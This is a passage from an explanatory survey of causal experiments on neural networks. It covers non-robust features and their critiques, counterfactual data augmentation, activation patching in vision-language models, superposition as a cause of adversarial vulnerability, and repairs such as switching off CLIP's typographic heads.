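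If the researcher moves the lamp, the rendering program also updates the shadows and reflections, whereas brightening a photograph by hand leaves the shadows where they were. Rendering thus captures the total effect of lighting on the image. The researcher can also switch shadows off to see how much of that effect passes through them.

With exact settings, a researcher can test combinations that rarely occur in photographs. Given 36 poses, 5 kinds of lighting and 10 backgrounds, they can render all 1,800 combinations for one car. They can then average the effect of pose over every kind of lighting and background, or examine it separately in each. If a network fails on a car seen from below only when the background is sky, for example, the combination causes the failure, and an experiment that changed the pose against a single background could have missed it.

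Khanzadeh and colleagues had similar control over their digit puzzles, but they had trained their networks on such images. A network trained on photographs may fail on a rendered car only because the paint looks artificial. Geirhos and colleagues had the same problem with silhouettes. The researcher should first confirm that the network recognises the rendered car in an ordinary pose and setting, and then photograph a real car in some of the poses that caused errors.

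## Experiments on training data: altering what the network can learn

Editing an input shows whether a trained network depends on some property of that input, but not what in the network's training caused that dependence. To find the cause, researchers intervene on the training set, train a new network from scratch on the altered data, and measure its behaviour on ordinary images or texts.

These experiments are slow because each version of the dataset needs at least one full training run. But they let researchers break every link between inputs and labels except one and see whether a network can learn from the link that remains. Researchers cannot test this by editing inputs.

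### Labels that match only the perturbation

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this with adversarial perturbations. They proposed that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the label in ordinary images, but that a small perturbation can reverse. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

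E[y f(x)] > 0,

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for every image:

E[min y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

To test the idea, they trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and picked a target class for each training image. They perturbed the image until the network assigned it to the target class, then replaced the correct label with the target. Each perturbation was so small that, spread evenly over the image, it would shift every colour value by about 2 steps out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks simply mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "ship", for example.

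They made one version with random targets and another in which the original class fixed the target, so that, for instance, every dog got the same wrong label. New networks trained on these sets then classified ordinary test images, with these results:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
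| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The target labels were assigned at random, like treatments in a medical trial, so nothing in the original images could predict them. Whatever the new network learned must therefore have come from the perturbations. Because the network worked on ordinary images, the perturbations must contain patterns that also appear in ordinary images of the target class.

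The fixed targets are a harder test, which makes 43.7% more impressive than it looks. Suppose cats have A = 1 and B = 0.1, dogs have A = −1 and B = −0.1, and an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2. A cat perturbed towards "dog" has A = 0.8 and B = −0.1, and gets the label "dog". Two rules then fit the training set perfectly. A new network that learns that a positive A means "dog" will misclassify every ordinary cat and dog, while one that learns that a negative B means "dog" will classify them all correctly. A CIFAR-10 network that learned only the features people can see would therefore score close to zero on the test set, well below chance.

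Ilyas and colleagues also used the fixed-target set to study why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. They trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by attacks made for the original network. This fits the idea that different networks learn the same fragile patterns, although it is a correlation across five designs.

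### Rebuilding images without the fragile patterns

The mislabelled sets show that fragile patterns are enough for learning, but not whether removing those patterns would make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this too, using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both, then assigned the adjusted image the training image's label. In principle, the adjusted image carries only the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

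Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and under attacks of two sizes.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
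| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Both rebuilt sets came from the same procedure and were used for the same ordinary training, so the difference between 3.4% and 42.2% is good evidence that the content of the training images affects robustness. But the benefit vanishes at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reports little robustness under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, and concludes that vulnerability does not come from the data alone.

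Crawford and colleagues propose instead that fragile patterns survived the rebuilding, perhaps because robust features are themselves made up of many fragile ones. Most successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on "robust" images also changed the outputs of other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that the attacks exploited shared patterns rather than one network's quirks. If fragile patterns did survive, the experiment never achieved its intended intervention, and its failure at 8/255 is little evidence of how well training on truly clean data would work.

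### Leaks, bugs and other people's mistakes

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published six comments on the original paper, with replies. Commentators disputed what the mislabelled-data experiment meant, but nobody failed to reproduce the results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commentators who were sceptical at first rebuilt the experiment independently and found that it worked.

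One possibility is that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. Pushing an image towards "cat" may make it slightly more cat-like in ways people would recognise, and with random targets the rest of the image is uncorrelated with the assigned label, so it doesn't counteract this weak signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the mislabelled sets using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on random targets and 6.81% after training on fixed ones.

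Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result, and the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Leakage could account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above the 10% expected from guessing, and a more powerful classifier might find more leakage. This objection does not apply to the fixed-target result, because robust features there indicate the wrong class, and Goh accepts that fragile patterns plausibly explain most of that result.

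Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new network can use. Nakkiran designed an attack in which each step pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten others on the correct class. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network it was aimed at, but fooled a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then built a fixed-target training set from each kind of example. A network trained on the standard examples classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, while one trained on examples from Nakkiran's attack classified 2.5% correctly.

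Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand shifts of up to 0.9 on these images. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. In this case, fitting the wrong labels caused the vulnerability.

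Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, ran a version of the experiment without perturbations. A network trained briefly on CIFAR-10 labelled the training images, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace sees both this and the original experiment as cases of distillation, in which training on one network's outputs lets another network recover what the first has learned.

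The comparison is less damaging than it first seems, because a network's natural mistakes reflect patterns in the data. A network may call a horse on grass a frog because green backgrounds are more common in pictures of frogs, and a new network can learn that association from the mislabelled horse. Randomly chosen target labels have no such connection to the original image. The distillation account also does not easily explain Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. Their labels agreed with the first network's answers as well as those of the standard examples did, but a new network trained on them gained almost none of the first network's ability.

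In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they meant to claim only that removing the bugs would not be enough, not that all adversarial examples exploit useful patterns or that the dataset is the only cause. The experiments support this narrower claim well.

They also say that networks trained on their fixed-target set learned the fragile patterns in preference to the visible ones. This preference seems to depend on the attack. Nakkiran's network trained on standard examples with a limit of 8/255 predicted the wrong label paired with the visible content on 40.4% of test images, and the correct label on only 23.7%. Under a different measure of perturbation size, the correct label was more common, at 33.2% compared with 27.3%.

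Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of example are by comparing how four other networks of the same design responded to each image before and after an attack. If their outputs barely changed, the attack was counted as exploiting a quirk of its target network. By this measure, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network exploited quirks at 3/255, and almost none did at 8/255. However, a weakness common to all the networks would count as a pattern in the data, and such weaknesses could include the overlap between features that Gorton and Lewis blame.

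### Useful for what?

Li and colleagues questioned whether the fragile patterns are useful at all. They trained networks on rebuilt images without labels, using tasks such as filling in hidden parts of an image or recognising that two altered copies come from the same picture. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method with natural images.

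On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the fragile patterns scored 0.645 with ordinary labelled training and 0.074 with the method based on altered copies. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.775, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

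The newer results limit the original finding but do not refute it. When a method learns to reconstruct or match whole images, keeping a pattern that makes up a tiny part of the image does little to improve its performance, even if that pattern predicts the label very well. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and the newer results do not change that correlation. They do undermine the suggestion that any good learner would find these patterns.

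The patterns also occur in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target experiment on five collections of small images. The new networks reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, Goh's objection applies, and some of this accuracy may come from leakage.

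Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on the fragile patterns. On clean tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. On slides degraded by noise, blur and similar effects, the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. Pneumonia was the only collection where the ordinary network still scored higher on degraded images. The comparison is suggestive, but adversarial training changes more than a network's use of fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues found that it also protects against the quirks.

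A pattern that helps on average can still mislead on a particular image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs and found 2,140 that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these correctly. They take this as evidence that fine detail had misled it. Part of the improvement is probably due to selection, because the network had got every one of these images wrong, so changing its answers could raise its score but not lower it.

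### Planting the correlation on purpose

In all these experiments, the fragile patterns are whatever an attack finds, and nobody can say what they depict. With a toy dataset, researchers know what the planted cue is because they chose it. In the coloured-block images of Tang and colleagues, for example, shape is the genuine cue and block colour is the planted one, which matches the class 80% of the time.

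Shape perfectly predicts the label, so a network doesn't need colour. But colour is probably easier to learn than shape, and if an image had three blocks, guessing the label from the most common colour would be right about 91% of the time. The attack on the ordinarily trained network turned blue blocks in triangle pictures and red blocks in circle pictures green, the colour associated with squares. It turned pictures of squares entirely red.

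The researchers know which pattern is spurious, so they can check by eye what an attack has altered. But the toy experiment cannot show that ordinary photographs contain anything similar, because the researchers planted the pattern themselves.

In their toy example, Tang and colleagues changed the training method but kept the dataset the same, so they did not test whether the colour correlation caused the vulnerability. Retraining the ordinary network on randomly coloured blocks would test this. Khanzadeh and colleagues did something similar when they randomised some of the colours in their digit puzzles, but they did not test adversarial attacks.

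*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* describes a more abstract toy setting in which the researchers intervene on the training data. Each example has a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that usually does. The researchers fit a classifier, perturb the training examples against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed examples with their correct labels. They then test both classifiers on data where the spurious feature doesn't help predict the label.

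A rough calculation shows why perturbing the data can help or hurt. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label and the spurious one 0.5. A perturbation of 0.4 against the label leaves 0.6 and 0.1, which raises the core feature from twice to six times the strength of the spurious one. If the spurious feature starts at 1.8 instead, the same perturbation leaves 0.6 and 1.4, and the spurious feature goes from 1.8 times to more than twice the strength of the core one. The study's results follow this pattern. When the correlation was very strong, perturbing the data helped if the core feature was easier to learn. When the correlation was moderate, perturbations that limit the change to each value helped under a wider range of conditions.

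### Editing texts so that the label flips

Researchers can easily break a correlation they planted because they know where it is, but nobody has a complete list of the spurious cues in ordinary text. Counterfactually augmented data avoids the need for such a list by relying on people's understanding of what a text means. A person edits a training text as little as possible so that its correct label changes, and the network is trained on both versions.

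Kaushik and colleagues (2020) had people edit film reviews to reverse the verdict, and edit pairs of sentences to change whether one follows from the other. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited texts did badly on the other set. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both, and depended less on irrelevant words, such as those naming a film's genre.

Suppose 100 reviews mention horror and 80 of them are negative. If an editor reverses each verdict but leaves the genre alone, the edited reviews also mention horror, and 80 are positive and 20 negative. The combined set has 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts the label, even though nobody had to identify it as a problem. The editing does intervene on the training data, but edited reviews are a lenient test of its effect because the same editors' habits appear in both the training and test sets.

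*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) found that narrow edits can stop a classifier from learning genuine cues that the editors left alone, and can make existing spurious correlations worse. The first problem arises because the method treats everything that stays the same within a pair as irrelevant. If an editor changes "dull" to "gripping" but leaves "I kept checking my watch", the remark about the watch appears once with each label, just like the word "horror".

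A hypothetical dataset illustrates the second problem. It has 100 positive reviews, 20 of which contain the word "not", and 100 negative reviews, 30 of which contain it. Editors turn the positive reviews negative mostly by inserting "not", so 70 of the new negative reviews contain it. They turn the negative reviews positive mostly by deleting "not", so only 10 of the new positive reviews contain it. Among reviews with "not", the share that are negative rises from 60% in the original set to 77% in the combined set of original and edited reviews. This stronger correlation could make a classifier more likely to misclassify "not once was I bored" as negative.

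Recent methods try to make the edits more varied, often by having a language model write them. *CoBA* (2025) uses a vote among models to find words that may carry spurious correlations, and aims to counter several kinds of correlation at once. *SALAD* (2025) pairs each text with two others. One keeps the original's structure and label, and the other, written by a language model, has the opposite label. The network learns to represent the original more like the text that shares its label. Both papers report better performance on data from other sources, but SALAD also changes the training objective, so its gains do not show the effect of the edited texts alone.

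*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) applies the idea to the earlier mislabelled-data experiment. It replaces adversarial noise with changes that keep the input plausible, and reports that networks trained on the changed inputs depend less on spurious correlations.

Editing has also had side effects in the training of reward models, which score a language model's answers so that engineers can train it to give better ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes using a language model to improve or worsen an answer in one respect, such as accuracy, and warns that other properties may change too. A more accurate answer may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to prefer length. The paper proposes showing the same two answers again with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Because neither answer helps with that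 question, the reward model has to learn that being longer does not make an answer better.

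## Experiments inside the network: intervening on activations and features

A program that runs a neural network can read and overwrite any of its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. By overwriting activations, researchers can look for where in the network a failure arises, which editing inputs and retraining do not reveal.

Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers. A transformer that answers questions about images cuts the image into patches and the question into words or parts of words. Each piece, called a token, gets a list of numbers, and every layer updates all the lists. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and small sub-networks process each token separately. At the end, the model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and usually picks the word with the highest score.

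### Information that a network holds but may not use

Researchers often study a layer by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the property, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a layer in a tumour detector holds two numbers, h₁ for the darkness of the stain and h₂ for the density of the cells, and later layers use only h₂. A probe could predict the stain's darkness perfectly from h₁, but that accuracy shows only an association. Intervening on h₁ tests whether it affects the output, and here do(h₁ = dark) would leave the output unchanged.

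*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study why vision-language models misreport what an image shows. A model shown a blue banana may call it yellow, either because it did not encode the colour or because its general knowledge of bananas overrode what it encoded. The paper tested ten models on 493 recoloured images, and their final scores favoured the visible colour over the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases. Probes could decode the visible colour from early layers with an average AUROC above 0.86, and they performed about equally well whether or not the model answered correctly.

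This makes it unlikely that the models failed to register the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that the gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer predicted success much better than did the strength of the colour signal in earlier layers (correlations of 0.85 and 0.20). That comparison is less informative, because a model chooses its answer from the last layer's scores.

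### Activation patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers copy its activation from one run of the network into another. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) sets out the usual steps. The researcher runs the network on a clean input, saves the component's activation, and records a score, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. The researcher then records the score for a perturbed input that leads to the wrong answer. In a third run, the network receives the perturbed input again, but the program replaces the component's activation with the saved one, and the later layers work from the replacement. The recovered share is

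(patched score − perturbed score) / (clean score − perturbed score).

Suppose the clean score is 4, the perturbed score −2 and the patched score 2.5. The perturbation lowered the score by 6 and the patch raised it by 4.5, so the patch recovered 4.5/6 = 75% of the drop. The score is also positive again, so the network ranks the right answer above the wrong one.

The component is a mediator between the perturbation and the answer, and the recovered share measures how much of the perturbation's effect can be undone by setting the component's activation. The researcher sets both the input and the activation, so confounding is not a problem.

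A component's recovered share depends on the other components, so a share of 75% does not mean that the component is responsible for three-quarters of the effect. If two heads carry the same signal and the network needs only one of them, restoring either recovers 100%, and the two shares add up to 200%. If the network needs both, restoring only one recovers nothing. Researchers who patch one component at a time would overrate each head in the first case and overlook both in the second.

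### Does the readable answer affect the output?

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) used patching to test whether information readable from a model's middle layers affects its output. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in an image. Zhang applied each model's final read-out step to its middle layers, which gives the answer the model would have produced had it stopped there. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model, at least one middle layer favoured the correct answer.

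Zhang then replaced a single token's activation at one layer with one from a question the model had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 errors in one model and none of 44 in another. In the third, no choice of layer and token corrected more than one of 50. Zhang concludes that the models encode the correct answer but that this encoding has no effect on the output.

The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Zhang paired questions with opposite correct answers so that the second question couldn't simply supply its own answer. But with only two possible answers, the correct answer to the second question is then the same as the model's original error, so even a completely successful transplant would leave the answer wrong.

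The middle layers also may not have held the correct answer at all. They had favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly output "no", but had favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly output "yes". Middle layers that leaned towards "yes" regardless of the image would produce the same pattern.

Patching a single token may also be too narrow to change a model's answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from runs with ordinary images, such as a yellow banana, into runs with recoloured versions of those images. Replacing only the last token's activation changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in at most 1% of cases, while replacing every token's activation at one layer did so in 60% to 84%.

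The second figure was almost bound to be high, because if every activation at a layer comes from the yellow banana, the later layers can only repeat what they did for that image. Patching the image and text tokens separately is more informative. Patching only the image tokens changed 51 to 84 answers in 100, while patching only the text tokens changed at most two. The colour information was therefore spread across the image tokens, where a patch to one token could easily miss it.

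### Tracing hallucinations in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, located a failure in more detail. They asked five models 1,000 questions each about whether an object was in an image. The object was absent but often appears with those shown, such as a fork with a plate. The models wrongly said "yes", an error known as hallucination, in 12.6% to 15.9% of cases.

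For the perturbed run, Liu and colleagues added enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. They then restored one component at a time, either all the attention heads in a layer or the layer's sub-network that processes each token separately, and measured the change in the score. They counted a component as relevant if its effect differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations between correct answers and hallucinations, and the difference stayed significant after correcting for the number of components tested.

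Between 26 and 48 components met this standard in each model. Liu and colleagues assigned those with a larger effect during correct answers to a "visual grounding" pathway, and those with a larger effect during hallucinations to a "hallucination" pathway. The components overlapped a great deal in function. Restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, only 32% of the sum of its components' individual effects.

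In every model, the grounding components pushed towards the right answer when the model answered correctly and towards the wrong answer when it hallucinated. Liu and colleagues treat this reversal as a signature of hallucination, but it is partly a result of the experiment's design. When a model hallucinates, its clean run already favours the wrong answer, so restoring any component that passes on the clean run's answer will tend to push towards that wrong answer.

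Sorting components by comparing two groups of questions is still partly correlational, because the groups may differ in other ways. A more direct test is to weaken the suspected components and count the errors. Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by a factor between 0 and 0.75, which they chose using 100 questions and tested on 400 others. Hallucinations fell by up to 76%, while accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points.

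The small loss in performance matters as much as the 76%, since a model that said "no" to everything would never hallucinate an object. As a control, Liu and colleagues applied the same weakening to an equal number of randomly chosen components. They also tried two methods that shift activations along a fixed direction, which worked less well. The intervention also reduced errors about relations between objects, but not errors about attributes such as colour. The size of the benefit is uncertain because, at the rates given above, 400 questions would include only about 50 to 64 hallucinations.

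An earlier study, *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025), examined why LLaVA-1.5 agrees with absurd statements about images. Patching corrected about 23% of the errors, and Thube checked the results against patches taken from random, unrelated runs. However, Thube located the largest effects in "cross-attention" layers, which other designs use. LLaVA converts the image into tokens and feeds them to an ordinary language model, so it is unclear which part of the network Thube means.

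### How overlapping features add up

None of these experiments used perturbations designed to be too small to notice. One hypothesis explains adversarial examples by superposition inside the network. Researchers supported it first with a correlation and then with interventions.

The hypothesis assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions. To represent a third feature, the network has to let some directions overlap, and a change in one feature then looks like a small change in others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

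aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap and is zero for perpendicular directions. The sum is called interference, and it usually stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. The network can then filter it out by ignoring readings below a threshold.

An attacker can instead shift many features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.2, and a perturbation shifts each of them by 0.05 in the direction that raises the target's reading. Each one adds only 0.01, but together they add

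100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.

That is as large a change as raising the target feature from 0 to 1. Shifts with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the reading by about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why tailored changes to pixels work better than random ones. Here the changes are to features, and the overlaps between features determine which changes add up.

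### From a correlation to an intervention

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks packed more features into each dimension when the features were sparser. Elhage and colleagues then attacked the networks with perturbations one-tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to extend this result to real networks because there were already good explanations of adversarial examples that did not involve superposition.

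The researchers set the sparsity themselves, but the link between superposition and vulnerability was still a correlation. Sparsity could also affect vulnerability in a way that doesn't involve superposition, which would make it a confounder.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with a stronger attack. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied the chance that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

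Gorton and Lewis describe sparsity as an instrumental variable, which researchers vary to change a suspected cause, in this case superposition. This works only if the instrument affects the outcome solely through that cause. Sparsity does not fully meet this condition, because it also changes the inputs on which vulnerability is measured. At the sparsest setting, a typical input contains 10 features instead of 100. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparse networks look more robust, because fewer output units are active and available to attack. If so, the experiment understates the effect of superposition. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure the size or direction of this bias.

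They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training a second network at each level of sparsity on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. These networks were more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained network. This partly answers the worry about sparsity, since both networks in a pair were trained at the same level of sparsity.

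Gorton and Lewis conclude that robustness controls superposition, but they intervened on the training method, which could have increased robustness and reduced superposition through separate mechanisms. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

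The researchers could do only the second experiment on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The more robust the ResNet18 was, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with a given number of features.

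They interpret the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes activations vary along fewer directions, which could make them easier to reconstruct. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through interference, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Testing random noise of the same size would show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

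### Deriving the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which the correct answer is known even after a perturbation. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, then computes a score for each class. When m is smaller than k, the directions that represent the classes have to overlap.

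They then derived the best attack. Let W be the matrix that maps the input into the m dimensions, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions from which the network reads the correct class s and a wrong class t. A perturbation δ changes the lead of t over s by

(wₜ − wₛ) · Wδ.

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ). In these networks, the attack therefore changes each class's evidence in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and wₜ − wₛ.

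Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so that an attack from 1 to 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the push is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is about −1.4, and the attack sharply reduces that evidence. This reduction helps the attacker even though the evidence for class 3 does not affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence.

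Stevinson and colleagues compared the derived attack with those found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was about zero. The close match is unsurprising, because projected gradient descent follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the lead is the derived direction. An attack that uses no gradients still reached a similarity of 0.55 in the largest network.

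Their interventions on the overlaps are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions were perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's evidence.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension. The figures are percentages of inputs classified correctly under attack.

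| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Moving right along a row increases superposition but also adds classes. With more classes, the leading class tends to win by a smaller margin, so a perturbation of a given size can more easily change the answer. Comparing the two rows avoids this problem. The network with 8 classes in 2 dimensions was right 11.1% of the time, while the one with 10 classes in 5 dimensions was right 87.2% of the time. The extra dimensions helped despite the additional classes, as the superposition account predicts.

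Superposition may also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they don't interfere, so Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the features in the training data were correlated. When the features were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When some features were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern linked all the features, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

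### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their toy networks were vulnerable even though they had learned the task and, in the simplest version, the features in the data were uncorrelated, which rules out misleading correlations as the cause. But a network can also be vulnerable without any overlap between features, like the hypothetical classifier that told cats from dogs by a single number and so had no second feature to overlap with.

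It is harder to tell how much superposition matters for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the correct one and the attacker's target. With a layer of 2 dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% but the correlation fell to 0.16.

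The effect can also appear without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the network's activations varied along fewer directions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition could therefore matter a lot in some ordinary networks and very little in others. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images, but they did not test this.

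### Repairing the components that cause a failure

If researchers can find the components that cause a failure, they may be able to adjust them without retraining the whole network. A good target is a component they can adjust to reduce the failure without doing much harm to the network's other behavior. Suppose that switching off unit A cuts the error rate on perturbed images from 30% to 10% but raises it on clean images from 5% to 25%. Switching off unit B instead cuts the error rate on perturbed images to 15% and raises it on clean images only to 5.5%. B is the better target, even though A has the larger effect on the failure, because the network's accuracy on clean images depends much more on A.

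*Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (Vares and Johnson, 2025) surveys methods of this kind. CARE estimates each neuron's average causal effect on the unwanted behaviour, then searches for new weights for the responsible neurons, aiming to preserve accuracy. CCBR finds faulty neurons by counterfactual tracing and balances several goals when adjusting them. Vares and Johnson write that both methods are computationally demanding and can reduce accuracy, and that the field has no standard benchmark for comparing repairs.

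*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) repaired a more specific failure in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone writes the word "banana" on a picture of another object, CLIP may classify the picture as a banana. Probes showed that attention heads add the information about the written word, which appears abruptly in the second half of the network.

Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on writing in the image. They then switched the heads off one by one, starting at the top of the list, and kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a percentage point. The heads they left off never made up more than about a tenth of the total.

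The repair improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading words, and reduced accuracy on the original pictures by less than 1%. It also helped on photographs of real objects with words attached. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.74 points, on pictures of aircraft.

Hufe and colleagues tested whether the selected heads caused the failure by adjusting how strongly those heads attended to the image. The written word had less effect when they reduced this attention and more when they increased it. This graded response is better evidence than the ranking by attention, since a head could attend to writing without affecting the answer. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that ranking by attention becomes less reliable in deeper models, and proposes choosing heads by their estimated causal effect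 instead.

The repaired CLIP is worse at reading, so it suits only tasks where text in the image does not matter. CLIP was also relatively easy to repair, because a small group of its heads specialised in the information that caused the errors. The repairs in the blue-banana study achieved much less. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues shifted activations in early layers towards the visible colour, which improved results by at most 3.8% and made them worse in some set-ups. Zhang's correction fixed 85.9% of one class of errors in LLaVA, but a user would already need to know the correct answer to decide when to apply it.

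### States the network never reaches by itself

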